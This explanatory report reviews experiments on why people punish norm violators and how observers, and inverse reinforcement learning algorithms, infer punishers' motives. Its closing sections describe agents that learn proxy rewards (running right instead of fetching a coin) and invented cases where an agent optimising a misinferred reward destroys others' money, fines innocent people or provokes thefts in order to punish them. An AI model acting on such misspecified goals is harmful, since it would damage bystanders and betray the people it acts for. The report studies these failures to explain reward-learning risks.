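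In the 2016 experiment, people were no more likely to punish a more serious violation. They may still have cared more about it, because they also worried more about retaliation. Suppose that somebody values confronting a minor offender at 3 and the risk of retaliation reduces that value by 2, while for a serious offender the figures are 6 and 5. The net gain is 1 in both cases, so a researcher whose model left out retaliation would conclude that the seriousness of the offence did not matter.

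Experimenters cannot stage most of the conflicts people have with family, friends and colleagues. Molho and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to report norm violations they experienced in daily life and how they responded. People were more likely to confront offenders when they were the victims themselves, had more power or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip when they had less power and when the violation was severe.

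Each of these patterns fits several motives. Powerful people may confront offenders because they have less to fear, because they feel responsible for upholding rules or because doing so displays their status. Someone who values the offender probably expects to go on dealing with them, and so may gain if the offender reforms. Victims may want revenge, but they may also be the people most likely to suffer if the offence happens again. Nobody can say how much a rebuke harms the person who delivers it (the fee) or the person who receives it (the fine), so a researcher cannot calculate an α or a σ from such reports.

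### Is costly punishment rare?

In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala questioned whether we can learn much about ordinary life from punishment experiments. He distinguished a narrow reading, in which the experiments measure a psychological tendency, from a wide one, in which they show how people sustain cooperation outside the laboratory. He found no evidence that individuals in small egalitarian societies maintain cooperation by punishing free riders at a loss to themselves, and argued that real communities usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish.

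Some other evidence fits his view. Claessens and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in both industrialised and small-scale societies are reluctant to punish their peers. They note that institutions in small-scale societies often compensate victims and prevent feuds. They suspect that participants in anonymous games hold back from punishing because they fear retaliation or a bad reputation, although neither is possible there. If so, habits from daily life may suppress punishment in the laboratory as well as encourage it.

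Guala's critics could point to Mathew and Boyd's 2011 report that punishment helps sustain cooperation in raids by the Turkana, a herding people in East Africa. But the community organises much of that punishment, an arrangement Guala thought typical. Simon Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever the threat of it works, because few people then misbehave. This is a good reason not to infer from a lack of punishment that people are unwilling to punish. It also makes the theory harder to test, since punishment could be rare either because everyone fears it or because nobody would carry it out.

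Guala's main claim is about how communities sustain cooperation, and it could be true even if many people would like to take revenge or enforce a norm. But if he is right, a learner that observes daily life will see few individuals accept a personal loss to punish someone. Those few may be unusually powerful or safe from retaliation, and their motives may differ from those of people who did not punish.

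## How people and algorithms infer motives from punishment they observe

People in daily life rarely see enough of a punisher's choices to fit a statistical model, but they still infer a motive, often from a single act. Psychologists explain this as inverse planning, in which an observer assumes that other people weigh the consequences of their actions, and works back from an action to the desires and beliefs that would have led to it. A computer does much the same task in inverse reinforcement learning.

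*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she likes its food best. Such inferences also depend on what else the person could have done. If Alice and Bob share one burrito, they are probably close, but this is less certain if they could only afford one. Similarly, a fine is weaker evidence that the punisher wanted to do harm if they had no other way to object.

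### What observers think punishers care about

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built an inverse planning model of how people interpret punishment by an authority. The observer imagines the authority choosing between harsh punishment, mild punishment and none. Leaving out some constants, the authority's utility for each option is

U = bT + jJ + sS

T is the effect on the target, which is negative for any punishment and zero for doing nothing. S is what the authority personally gains or loses. J is highest when the harm to the target matches the wrongness of the act, and falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh. The weights b, s and j measure how much the authority cares about T, S and J, respectively. The authority wants to hurt the target if b is negative and protect them if b is positive.

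The observer assumes that the authority sometimes makes mistakes but is more likely to choose options with higher utility. A harsh punishment could mean that the act was very wrong, that the authority dislikes the target, or both. The observer therefore jointly revises beliefs about the three weights and how wrong the act was.

These weights only partly match the five motives. A negative b resembles spite, though it may apply only to one person or group. A high j is closest to norm enforcement, but Radkani and colleagues note that people may want proportionate punishment as retribution, to restore a balance, or to deter. The model has no term for payoff gaps or reputation, and it treats victims and onlookers the same.

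The researchers tested the model in three preregistered experiments with 1,254 adults in the United States. Participants read about imaginary societies, so that their opinions about real offences would not affect their answers. In one story, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Some versions described the act as harmful or harmless, and others described the authority as caring or not caring about justice. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, and how biased and selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before learning the authority's response, and again for each possible response.

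In the first experiment, 358 participants rated an act 0.65 points more wrong on average when the authority punished it than when the authority did nothing. The difference was 1.28 points when they had read that the authority cared about justice. Going by the coefficients, the difference was still about 0.7 points when the authority did not care about justice, although Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in that case.

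Punishing could make the authority seem more or less just, depending on the act. The table gives the differences that the published coefficients imply.

| What participants had read about the act | Rated concern for justice if the authority punished, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| It was wrong | 2.2 points higher |
| It was somewhat wrong | 1.0 points higher |
| It was not wrong | 1.5 points lower |

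Authorities who punished also seemed more biased against the target and slightly more selfish, although the stories stated that punishing brought them no direct benefit.

In most of these stories, punishment cost the authority nothing. The third experiment, with 361 people, comes closest to costly punishment, because the authority sometimes paid to punish and sometimes profited from it. Participants considered authorities less selfish, and somewhat more just, when they acted against their own interest. But there was some evidence that a cost also strengthened participants' conclusions about bias, so that an authority who paid to punish a harmless act would seem more hostile than one who punished it for free. This effect was significant only when the researchers used participants' own estimates of the cost. It would make sense, because paying to punish shows that the authority had a strong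 motive without showing which motive it was.

Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first experiment and used it to predict how average beliefs would change in the other two. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for justice, 0.90 for bias and 0.65 for selfishness. Regressions that predicted each rating separately from the harm to the target and the cost to the authority reached correlations of at most 0.70, 0.45, 0.81 and 0.49, respectively.

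These correlations are between averages, so they do not show that each participant reasoned this way. The experiments also cannot show whether people infer motives correctly, because the authorities were fictional and had no real motives.

### How two observers reach opposite conclusions

An invented example shows how the same punishment can support opposite conclusions. Anna and Ben see Paji take all of Tudo's jats. Beforehand, both think there is a 60 per cent chance that Paji is fair, a 20 per cent chance that Paji is hostile to Tudo and a 20 per cent chance that Paji is friendly to Tudo. But Anna is 90 per cent sure that daxing is wrong, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it is harmless. They agree on how likely each kind of authority is to punish harshly:

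| | If daxing is wrong (per cent) | If daxing is harmless (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80 | 10 |
| Hostile | 80 | 80 |
| Friendly | 10 | 10 |

Anna therefore thinks that a fair Paji would punish harshly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. For Ben, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.17. By Bayes' rule, Anna's new probability that Paji is fair is

(0.6 × 0.73) / (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.71

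Replacing 0.73 with 0.17 gives 0.36 for Ben. So the punishment improves Anna's opinion of Paji and worsens Ben's. The next table shows how their beliefs change, in per cent, if Paji keeps punishing daxing harshly.

| | Before | After one punishment | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: Paji is fair | 60 | 71 | 73 |
| Ben: Paji is fair | 60 | 36 | 23 |
| Anna: Paji is hostile | 20 | 26 | 27 |
| Ben: Paji is hostile | 20 | 57 | 77 |
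| Anna: daxing is wrong | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Ben: daxing is wrong | 10 | 23 | 31 |

After four punishments, Anna and Ben have almost stopped changing their minds. They have practically ruled out two possibilities: that Paji is friendly, and that Paji is fair and daxing is harmless. Three explanations remain: Paji is fair and daxing is wrong, Paji is hostile and daxing is wrong, or Paji is hostile and daxing is harmless. Under all three, the probability of a harsh punishment is 80 per cent, so no number of punishments can change how likely one is relative to another. Anna and Ben therefore choose between them based on what they already believed about daxing.

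Likewise, someone who initially thinks inequity aversion is three times as likely as reciprocity will still think so after watching a thousand victims play the 70-and-50 game.

Radkani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a fourth experiment, where participants saw an authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group had read that daxing was wrong and another that it was harmless, and neither knew anything about the authority. At the end, the two groups still differed by 2.0 points on how wrong daxing was, and they now also differed by 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice. A third group, which had read only that the authority cared about justice, ended up within about a third of a point of the first group on both questions. People who see the same punishments can therefore come to agree, but not if they start with conflicting beliefs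 about the offence.

Observers learn more about the offence when they can rule out hostility. Suppose Ben knows that Paji would never want to hurt Tudo, and moves the 20 per cent he had given to hostility to friendliness. One harsh punishment would then raise his belief that daxing is wrong from 10 to 37 per cent, rather than 23 per cent. The second experiment, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the target. Participants with no information about the act or the authority's concern for justice learned more about whether the act was wrong when an ally punished, or when a competitor did nothing.

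Harsh punishment can also make people more tolerant of the offence. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, cites a 2005 study of young adults and illegal music sharing. When the penalties were more severe, those who had never shared files judged sharing more unethical, but those who had shared files judged it less unethical. Anna and Ben could not react like this, because punishment makes both of them more inclined to think that daxing is wrong. Radkani and colleagues did not observe such a backlash in their experiments either. They suggest a model could predict one if it included observers who think the authority benefits from suppressing behaviour that is morally right.

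### How targets judge their punishers

A target's opinion of the punisher's motive may affect whether the target retaliates. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020), in *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, asked 111 people to imagine taking $10 from another person when each had $30. The victim then reduced the taker's earnings by $20. Although this left both with $20, 77 per cent called the punishment biased or somewhat biased. When they compared it with the same punishment by an onlooker, 52 per cent thought the victim's punishment was more biased and 19 per cent thought the onlooker's was.

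Inverse planning can explain this difference. A victim may want revenge, so the same fine is weaker evidence that a victim cares about the rule.

In an experiment with 96 other people, one player could take money from another. Either the victim or an outsider from a different pair could then pay to punish the first player, who could pay to retaliate. First players stated in advance how they would respond to each level of punishment. They retaliated in 55 per cent of cases when the punisher was the victim and in 33 per cent when it was an outsider.

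The experiment shows that people retaliate more against victims who punish them, but the evidence that they do so because they suspect worse motives is indirect. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis did not ask the players what they thought of their punishers, and the survey used different people. The word "biased" is also vague, since someone who uses it might suspect revenge, spite or self-interest.

### Learning what another person would punish

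Observers can learn more when they see how someone reacts to many different situations. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues studied this with an ultimatum game over 100 cents in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024). Participants first responded to offers for themselves. They then accepted or rejected offers on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and after each decision they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again. The Teacher and the proposers were fictitious.

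For 100 of the 200 participants in the first experiment, the Teacher usually rejected offers of about 10 or 30 cents but accepted larger ones. For the other 100, the Teacher also usually rejected offers of about 70 or 90 cents, which favoured the Teacher. Participants gradually learned to decide as their Teacher wanted. Those whose Teacher disliked generous offers then became more likely to reject such offers when deciding for themselves, by 9 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 12 points for offers of 90 cents. The other group showed no such increase.

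Zhang and colleagues compared two explanations of how participants learned. In simple reinforcement learning, people learn separately for each size of offer whether accepting or rejecting matches the Teacher's wishes. In the alternative, which they call preference inference, people assume that the Teacher follows a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula and estimate its two weights, α (which the researchers call envy) and β (which they call guilt). The Teacher's utility from an offer x is

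U = x − α · max(50 − x, 0) − β · max(x − 50, 0)

Rejecting an offer gives the Teacher zero, so if the Teacher rejects 30, then 30 − 20α must be below zero and α must be above 1.5. A learner with a lower estimate moves it towards 1.5. If the Teacher accepts 30, α must be below 1.5, and a learner with a higher estimate should lower it. Similarly, rejecting 70 implies a β above 3.5.

These weights are twice as large as Fehr and Schmidt's, because the formula measures the distance from an equal share instead of the gap between the players. On Fehr and Schmidt's scale, a Teacher who rejects 70 has a β above 1.75, over their limit of 1.

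Preference inference fitted participants' choices better than three versions of reinforcement learning. A model in which people applied fixed values of α and β and learned nothing from the Teacher also fitted better than those three. Some of preference inference's advantage may therefore come from using one formula for all offers rather than from learning the Teacher's preferences.

The second experiment, with another 200 people, provides better evidence that participants inferred something general. They received no feedback on offers of about 10 or 90. A Teacher with an α above 1.5 will reject 10 as well as 30, and one with a β above 3.5 will reject 90 as well as 70. Participants who had seen the Teacher reject 70 became more likely to reject 90 on the Teacher's behalf. When they later decided for themselves, they rejected 90 about 6 percentage points more often than before, but this increase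 just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

This makes it unlikely that participants only memorised an answer for each offer. But they could have learned a simple rule such as "reject unequal offers" without estimating α and β. None of the reinforcement learning models included generalisation from one offer to similar ones, so the comparison does not rule out that kind of learning either.

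Preference inference also cannot show which motive participants thought the Teacher had, because it assumes inequity aversion from the start and so attributes every rejection to envy or guilt. Mild spite could equally lead a Teacher to reject only low offers. Reciprocity would also explain the rejections, because participants believed that people had chosen the offers.

The Teacher who also rejected generous offers is easier to interpret. Rejecting 90 would take only 10 from the proposer, so a spiteful person who accepts 50 would not do it. A generous offer is not unkind, so a person motivated by reciprocity would have no reason to reject it. The remaining explanations are a very strong dislike of being ahead and a rule of equal sharing. Again, preference inference would fit participants' choices whichever explanation they had in mind.

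Experimenters could test whether learners recognise reciprocity by letting a computer choose some of the offers and having the Teacher reject low offers only when a person made them. Learners who think the Teacher wants to retaliate against unkind people should then accept a low offer from the computer on the Teacher's behalf, even one of a size they had not seen before.

### Estimating rewards without naming the motives first

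Some algorithms estimate how rewarding each action is to a person without starting from a list of motives. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) uses one called hierarchical inverse Q-learning to analyse 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people about how much to contribute in public goods games. None of these decisions were about whom to punish, and only the 20-round games, with 498 of the players, included a condition with punishment.

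In ordinary Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each state. If it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and finds itself in state s′, it updates the table by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − k) · Q(s, a) + k · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here k is the speed of learning, δ is the weight on future rewards, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ in the new state. Inverse Q-learning estimates the rewards that make a person's actual choices most probable, assuming the person learns roughly like this. Hausladen and colleagues used five ranges of a player's contribution as the actions and five ranges of the rest of the group's average contribution as the states, so a reward function was a table of 25 numbers.

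The hierarchical version lets each player switch between several reward functions, which the researchers call intentions. It estimates how likely a player is to have each intention in each round and how often players switch. Before fitting it, the researchers sorted players into clusters by the shape of their contributions over time. Two players who suddenly stopped contributing could be in the same cluster even if one stopped in round 3 and the other in round 7.

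Some clusters contained steady free riders or steady cooperators. Others contained 628 players (21.4 per cent of the total) whom the researchers called Switchers, with an estimated 39 to 48 per cent chance of changing intention each round. Earlier studies had often labelled players who fitted no known type "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues argue that Switchers are a distinct type who explore different strategies, and that other players should be patient with them because their defections are often brief.

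Frequent switching between intentions is hard to distinguish from random choice. If a player changes intention half the time, the intention in one round doesn't help predict the intention in the next, as with coin tosses. A player with a single reward function who found high and low contributions about equally attractive could produce much the same record. Switchers also responded only weakly to what others contributed.

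Switchers were most common in the 7-round games and absent from the 30-round games. The researchers thought this might show that players settle on a strategy as they gain experience. But group size may explain some of the difference. The 7-round games, which accounted for 456 of the 628, had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while most of the longer games had groups of three to five.

The number of intentions is also partly a matter of judgement. Adding a second intention improved predictions of new data more than any later addition did. But the researchers also used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and the score rose with every added intention. Lower scores are normally better, so one intention is best by this measure.

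### Why an estimated reward is not yet a motive

Hausladen and colleagues, not the algorithm, named the two intentions "cooperative" and "defective", after plotting the estimates beside players' contributions. To label them consistently across clusters, they checked which intention most often peaked when contributions did. The "cooperative" intention is therefore the one that goes with high contributions, whatever the players' reasons for contributing.

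Players may contribute a lot because they care about the others, believe that everyone should do their share or want to match what others give. Selfish players may also contribute early so that others keep contributing, then stop near the end. Hausladen and colleagues describe one of their clusters this way, and acknowledge that similar contributions can come from different motives.

In a game with fines, a selfish player may contribute only to avoid them. The algorithm's states include what the others contributed but not how likely they are to punish, so it could wrongly infer that the player likes contributing. If the researchers then removed the option to punish, this player would stop contributing, but the estimated rewards would predict that they continue.

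A researcher who used the same method on punishment choices would also have to interpret the rewards. In the 70-and-50 game, the states could be whether the other player stole or did nothing, and the actions punishing or sparing. If most players punished thieves and spared those who did nothing, the algorithm would assign a higher reward to punishing after a theft and to sparing after no theft. These rewards only restate what the players did. They don't predict how the players would treat a thief poorer than themselves, because the table of rewards has no entry for that case.

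To make such a prediction, the researcher would have to describe each state by features such as the payoff gap, whether the theft was deliberate and who lost money, and assume that each feature affects the reward in the same way in every game. The algorithm could then find only motives that can be described with those features.

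## What happens when a learner fits the wrong motive

A learner can fit the wrong motive to someone's punishment choices and still predict them well. Whether the error does harm depends on how the learner's designers use the reward function it learned. Researchers have proved several general results about such errors in inverse reinforcement learning. The punishment examples below were invented for this report and apply those results and the earlier formulas.

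### What behaviour leaves open

In IRL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To work back from a policy to a reward function, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate analysed the three most common ones. An optimal agent always takes the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, and takes each action with a probability proportional to

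exp(w · Q)

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after that action if it chooses well from then on, and w measures how consistently it prefers better actions. In the third model, the agent also puts some value on keeping its behaviour random.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy if, and only if, they differ by some combination of two changes. The same is true of the third model. One of these changes is potential shaping, which adds

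δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ (phi) can assign any number to each situation, and δ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose a victim feels 20 pence worse when a theft happens and 20 pence better when the round ends, whatever they do in between. Apart from a small adjustment for discounting, the two feelings cancel out, so this victim punishes exactly as often as one who has neither.

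The other change keeps the average reward for each action the same but alters how the reward depends on what happens next. Suppose targets learn of a fine half the time. One punisher gets satisfaction worth 20 pence from every fine, and another gets satisfaction worth 40 pence, but only when the target learns of the fine. Both expect 20 pence worth of satisfaction from a fine that costs them 10 pence, so they punish equally often. If the experimenters then hide all fines, the first will keep punishing, but the second will have no reason to.

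An optimal agent's behaviour is consistent with even more motives, because it shows the best action in each situation but usually not how much better that action is than the others.

In the worst case, a tiny change in the environment can make a learned reward function useless. A punisher might gain £10.20 if the target learns of the fine and lose £9.80 if not. If the chance that the target learns of it is 50 per cent, the fine is worth 20 pence on average to this punisher, as it is to the other two. If the chance is 49 per cent, the fine is worth nothing on average, so this punisher has no reason to pay 10 pence for it.

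Nobody is likely to care that much whether a target hears of a 30-pence fine. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that some of their negative results may not hold if the true reward function comes from a limited set. A learner that considers only the five motives, with weights of a plausible size, is therefore less vulnerable to small changes in the environment, but it relies on the true motive being one of those five.

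### Which false assumptions do little harm

Skalse and Abate also worked out when a learner with a false behavioural model will still find a usable reward function. If the learner assumes that the agent is optimal, they found that essentially any error in the model will prevent this. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will still identify the best actions as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. To rank every possible policy correctly, it must have every part of the model right except w.

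Punishers may not meet even the weaker condition. Claessens and colleagues suspected that people in anonymous games hold back from punishing because they are used to fearing retaliation. Suppose this habit makes victims punish only 30 per cent of the time, even though punishing would better serve their own values. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that they prefer not to punish thieves.

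An error in w does less harm. Villin and colleagues show that someone who chooses more erratically than the learner assumes looks like someone whose rewards are all smaller by the same factor. The agent's best actions stay the same, and their upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches cause little loss.

But Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not allow this rescaling, because it fixes the value of a person's own money at 1. In the 70-and-50 game, for example, a victim with an α of 1.8, a β of 0 and a w of 20 per pound gains 26 pence from punishing a thief and loses 10 pence from punishing a player who took nothing. A learner that assumes a w of 10 has to double both figures to explain the same choices, which gives an α of 3.1 and a β of 0.5. A β of 0.5 means that someone who is well ahead would be equally happy to give a pound to the other player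 or keep it, whereas this victim would rather keep it.

Errors about the discount rate are more serious. Skalse and Abate found that any error in it, however small, can leave the learned reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance they call very large. In 2023, before this analysis, they had presumed that a learner with nearly the right discount rate would learn nearly the right behaviour.

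Wrong assumptions about discounting matter most for motives whose benefits come later, such as reputation. Suppose a punisher expects a reputational benefit of 80 pence next month but values it at only 36 pence today. A learner that assumes a discount of only 10 per cent will work back from 36 pence to a benefit of 40 pence. If the benefit were immediate and the fee were 50 pence, the punisher would pay, but the learner would predict that they would not.

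People also do not seem to discount future rewards at the constant rate that standard models assume. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, for agents without a constant discount rate, behaviour alone generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify even their best policy.

These theorems mostly concern the worst case, and errors may be smaller in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that false behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

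### When the learner does not know how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer without a behavioural model. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases. They showed that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

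Consider somebody who fines every thief and nobody else, in every game that anyone could devise. The table gives four explanations.

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To uphold a rule against stealing | Chooses well |
| Nothing | Fines thieves by reflex |
| To do exactly what they do in each situation | Chooses well, one step at a time |
| To undermine the rule against stealing | Always picks the worst option by their own standards |

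New games with poorer thieves or hidden fines could not separate these four explanations, because all four predict the same choice in every game. This problem is harder than telling two motives apart, which such games can often help to do.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. The second and third explanations require little more than a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and reverses it back in the planner. A realistic account of human biases would probably need a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann supported this last claim with informal arguments, not a proof, and acknowledged that program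 length depends on the programming language.

The earlier dispute over anonymous punishment is a more plausible example of this problem than the absurd reversed punisher. Under the habit explanation, people want a reputation but plan poorly, while under the rival explanation they simply want to punish and plan well. Testing whether anonymous punishment fades with experience can distinguish the two explanations only if habits fade and preferences do not.

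Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of them. In punishment experiments, a modest assumption would be that people who have passed a quiz on the rules do not systematically choose what they like least. This would exclude the reversed punisher but not the one who acts by reflex.

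### Following one mistake

Suppose the learner has the right behavioural model and gets only the motive wrong. Clara enforces a rule against stealing, and punishing a theft is worth 36 pence to her, whoever the victim is. The learner has thousands of her decisions from the 70-and-50 game, all with a fee of 10 pence and a fine of 30 pence. Every thief in these records stole on purpose and had more money than Clara after the theft.

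The learner uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula and fits α = 1.8 and β = 0. With these values, the formula gives Clara a gain of 20 × 1.8 − 10 = 26 pence from punishing a thief. Her real gain is also 26 pence (36 − 10). Punishing a player who took nothing would cost her the 10-pence fee under both the formula and her real motive. The learner therefore predicts all her choices in this game as well as anyone could, including how often she makes mistakes.

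The next table compares its predictions with Clara's behaviour in this game and in three new cases, assuming a w of 20 per pound.

| The person Clara could punish | Payoffs before punishment | Predicted chance of punishment (per cent) | Clara's actual chance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who got ahead (in the records) | 50, 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Player who took nothing (in the records) | 70, 50 | 12 | 12 |
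| Player who got ahead by luck | 50, 70 | 99 | 12 |
| Thief who is still poorer than Clara | 50, 30 | 12 | 99 |
| Thief who stole from somebody else | 100, 90, 50 | 12 | 99 |

The payoffs are in pence. Clara's payoff comes first, followed by that of the person she could punish. The last figure in the bottom row is the victim's payoff.

The learner is wrong in all three new cases. The lucky player and the thief who got ahead leave Clara with the same payoffs, so the formula gives the same prediction for both. In the last two cases Clara is not behind anyone, so the learner predicts that she will not pay.

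Clara is invented, but Bone and Raihani found that some real victims also punish thieves who end up no richer than they are. A learner that attributed all punishment to inequity aversion would fail to account for this.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the mistake

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on held-out data, which are records not used in training. If they held out a fifth of Clara's decisions, the learner would predict those as accurately as the rest. Everyone ahead of Clara is a thief in both the training and held-out records, so a model of her true motive would get the same score.

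Artificial agents have failed in similar ways. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game called CoinRun in which the coin was always on the right. Agents trained on it could learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which reward functions learned from preferences had minimal error on test data but led to poor behaviour when agents optimised them. Irrelevant features in the data, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the situation made this worse. In Clara's records, the payoff gap is an irrelevant feature because she does not care about it.

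Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) give another example in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. A formula without a term for altruism would misrepresent concern for others as inequity aversion. They tried to limit such errors by having people choose between randomly generated divisions of money and by comparing 526 formulas.

Stanley and colleagues' best single formula achieved 95.4 per cent of the improvement over chance that they could get by giving each participant a separate formula. Yet when they allowed two formulas, the second fitted 37 of the 73 participants better. A formula can therefore score well on average even when another fits about half the people better. They also found that people minded being ahead more than being behind. A learner that adopted Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is never larger than α could not discover this. The games involved no offence, so the results do not show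 which formula best describes punishers.

### When the mistake is harmless

The learner's mistake about Clara does no harm within the 70-and-50 game, even if an agent punishes on her behalf, because both reward functions lead to the same acts. Skalse and Abate note that when IRL is used only to imitate behaviour, the learned reward need not match the person's real intentions.

Outside that game, the damage depends on how often the two reward functions disagree. Suppose an agent punishes on Clara's behalf and follows the learned reward function exactly. Each time it spares a poorer thief, she loses the 26 pence that punishing would have been worth to her. Each time it fines a lucky player, she wastes the 10-pence fee. If each happens in one case in a hundred, she loses an average of about a third of a penny per case. She might well accept that loss in return for not having to decide herself.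 The lucky players might object, because they lose 30 pence each time they are fined.

However, people often use IRL because imitation is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that designers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system has to outperform people or work in new environments. The right motive matters most for these uses.

### What happens when an agent optimises the mistake

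The loss in the last example is small on the assumption that the agent cannot control which cases it meets. An agent that optimises a reward function can look for situations where that function gives high values, including situations missing from the data.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, some data still allow a reward function that scores well and leads to a very bad policy. The main cause is that optimisation takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. Similar problems remain when designers limit how far the agent's policy can change, a common precaution in training language models. The guarantee must also depend on the data covering the relevant situations, since the model of Clara makes no avoidable errors on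 its test data and still fails elsewhere.

Suppose an agent optimises the reward function learned from Clara. It has £1, and each of a hundred other people has £2, which they earned honestly. The agent can pay to destroy £1 of each person's money. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, its utility is 1 − 1.8, or −0.8, if it does nothing. If it pays k pounds, it ends up with £(1 − k) and everyone else has £1, so its utility is 1 − 2.8k. It would therefore pay up to 64 pence to destroy £100. Clara would pay nothing, because nobody has broken a rule.

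Researchers already build inequity aversion into artificial agents' rewards, but they choose the weights themselves instead of learning them from punishment. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies Fehr and Schmidt's formula to running totals of the agents' rewards, in which older rewards count for less.

Inequity aversion does not have to make such agents destructive. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), aversion to being ahead makes an agent share work that benefits everyone, such as cleaning. But the learner estimated Clara's β, her aversion to being ahead, as 0, so an agent with her estimated weights would not have this reason to help. It would mind only being behind, and it could avoid that by destroying other people's wealth.

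Mistakenly inferring spite would be worse. If Clara's records included only thefts, a σ of 1.2 would fit them as well as an α of 1.8 at this ratio. An agent with this spiteful reward function values each pound anyone else loses at £1.20, whether or not that person did anything wrong. The inequity-averse agent has no reason to keep punishing once nobody has more than it does, but the spiteful one would harm people who already had less.

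Even the right motive can be dangerous if the learner represents it badly. One reward function might give Clara 36 pence for every theft she punishes, and another might take 36 pence from her for every theft that goes unpunished. After the 10-pence fee for punishing, both make punishing a thief 26 pence better than doing nothing. Clara's records fit both equally well because she had no influence over whether people stole. But an agent with the first reward function would earn 26 pence for every theft it provoked and then punished, while an agent with the second would rather prevent thefts, since each would lose it at least 10 pence.

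A technical assumption can unintentionally determine which reward function the learner chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a learner can identify the reward function exactly if it knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. If the designers assume that never punishing is such a policy, the learner will choose the first reward function, even if Clara hates theft and would much rather prevent it.

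### Mistaking reputation for a norm

Other mistakes lead to wrong predictions in different situations. Suppose Dan punishes thieves only because other people will think well of him, and their good opinion is worth 36 pence to him. If an audience is present in every record, a learner could conclude that he enforces a rule against stealing. It would still correctly predict how he treats lucky players, poorer thieves and thefts from other people, provided that his audience approves of punishment in the same cases as the rule does. But if nobody can learn of the punishment, the learner would still predict a 99 per cent chance that Dan will punish, while the true chance is 12 per cent.

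An agent that acted for Dan on this basis would waste his money by fining thieves in secret. But it would fine only thieves, whereas the agent that misunderstood Clara would also fine innocent people.

The reverse mistake could do more harm. If a learner saw Clara punish only in public, it might conclude that she wanted a good reputation. An agent acting for her would then ignore thefts that nobody else would hear about, although she cares about those just as much. If the agent could choose where to act, it would go where the audience was largest rather than where it could do most to uphold the rule.

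### The motive people have and the motive they would endorse

So far, the right reward function has been the one that matches the person's real motive. A learner needs that function to predict what someone will do. An agent that acts for people may need a different one, because people sometimes have motives they wish they did not have.

Suppose Clara fined thieves out of envy, but thought envy was a poor reason to punish and wanted to enforce the rule against stealing no matter who broke it. A learner that correctly inferred inequity aversion would predict that she spares poorer thieves and fines lucky players, but she would object if an agent did either on her behalf. A learner that mistakenly inferred norm enforcement would predict her behaviour less accurately but give the agent a goal she approved of.

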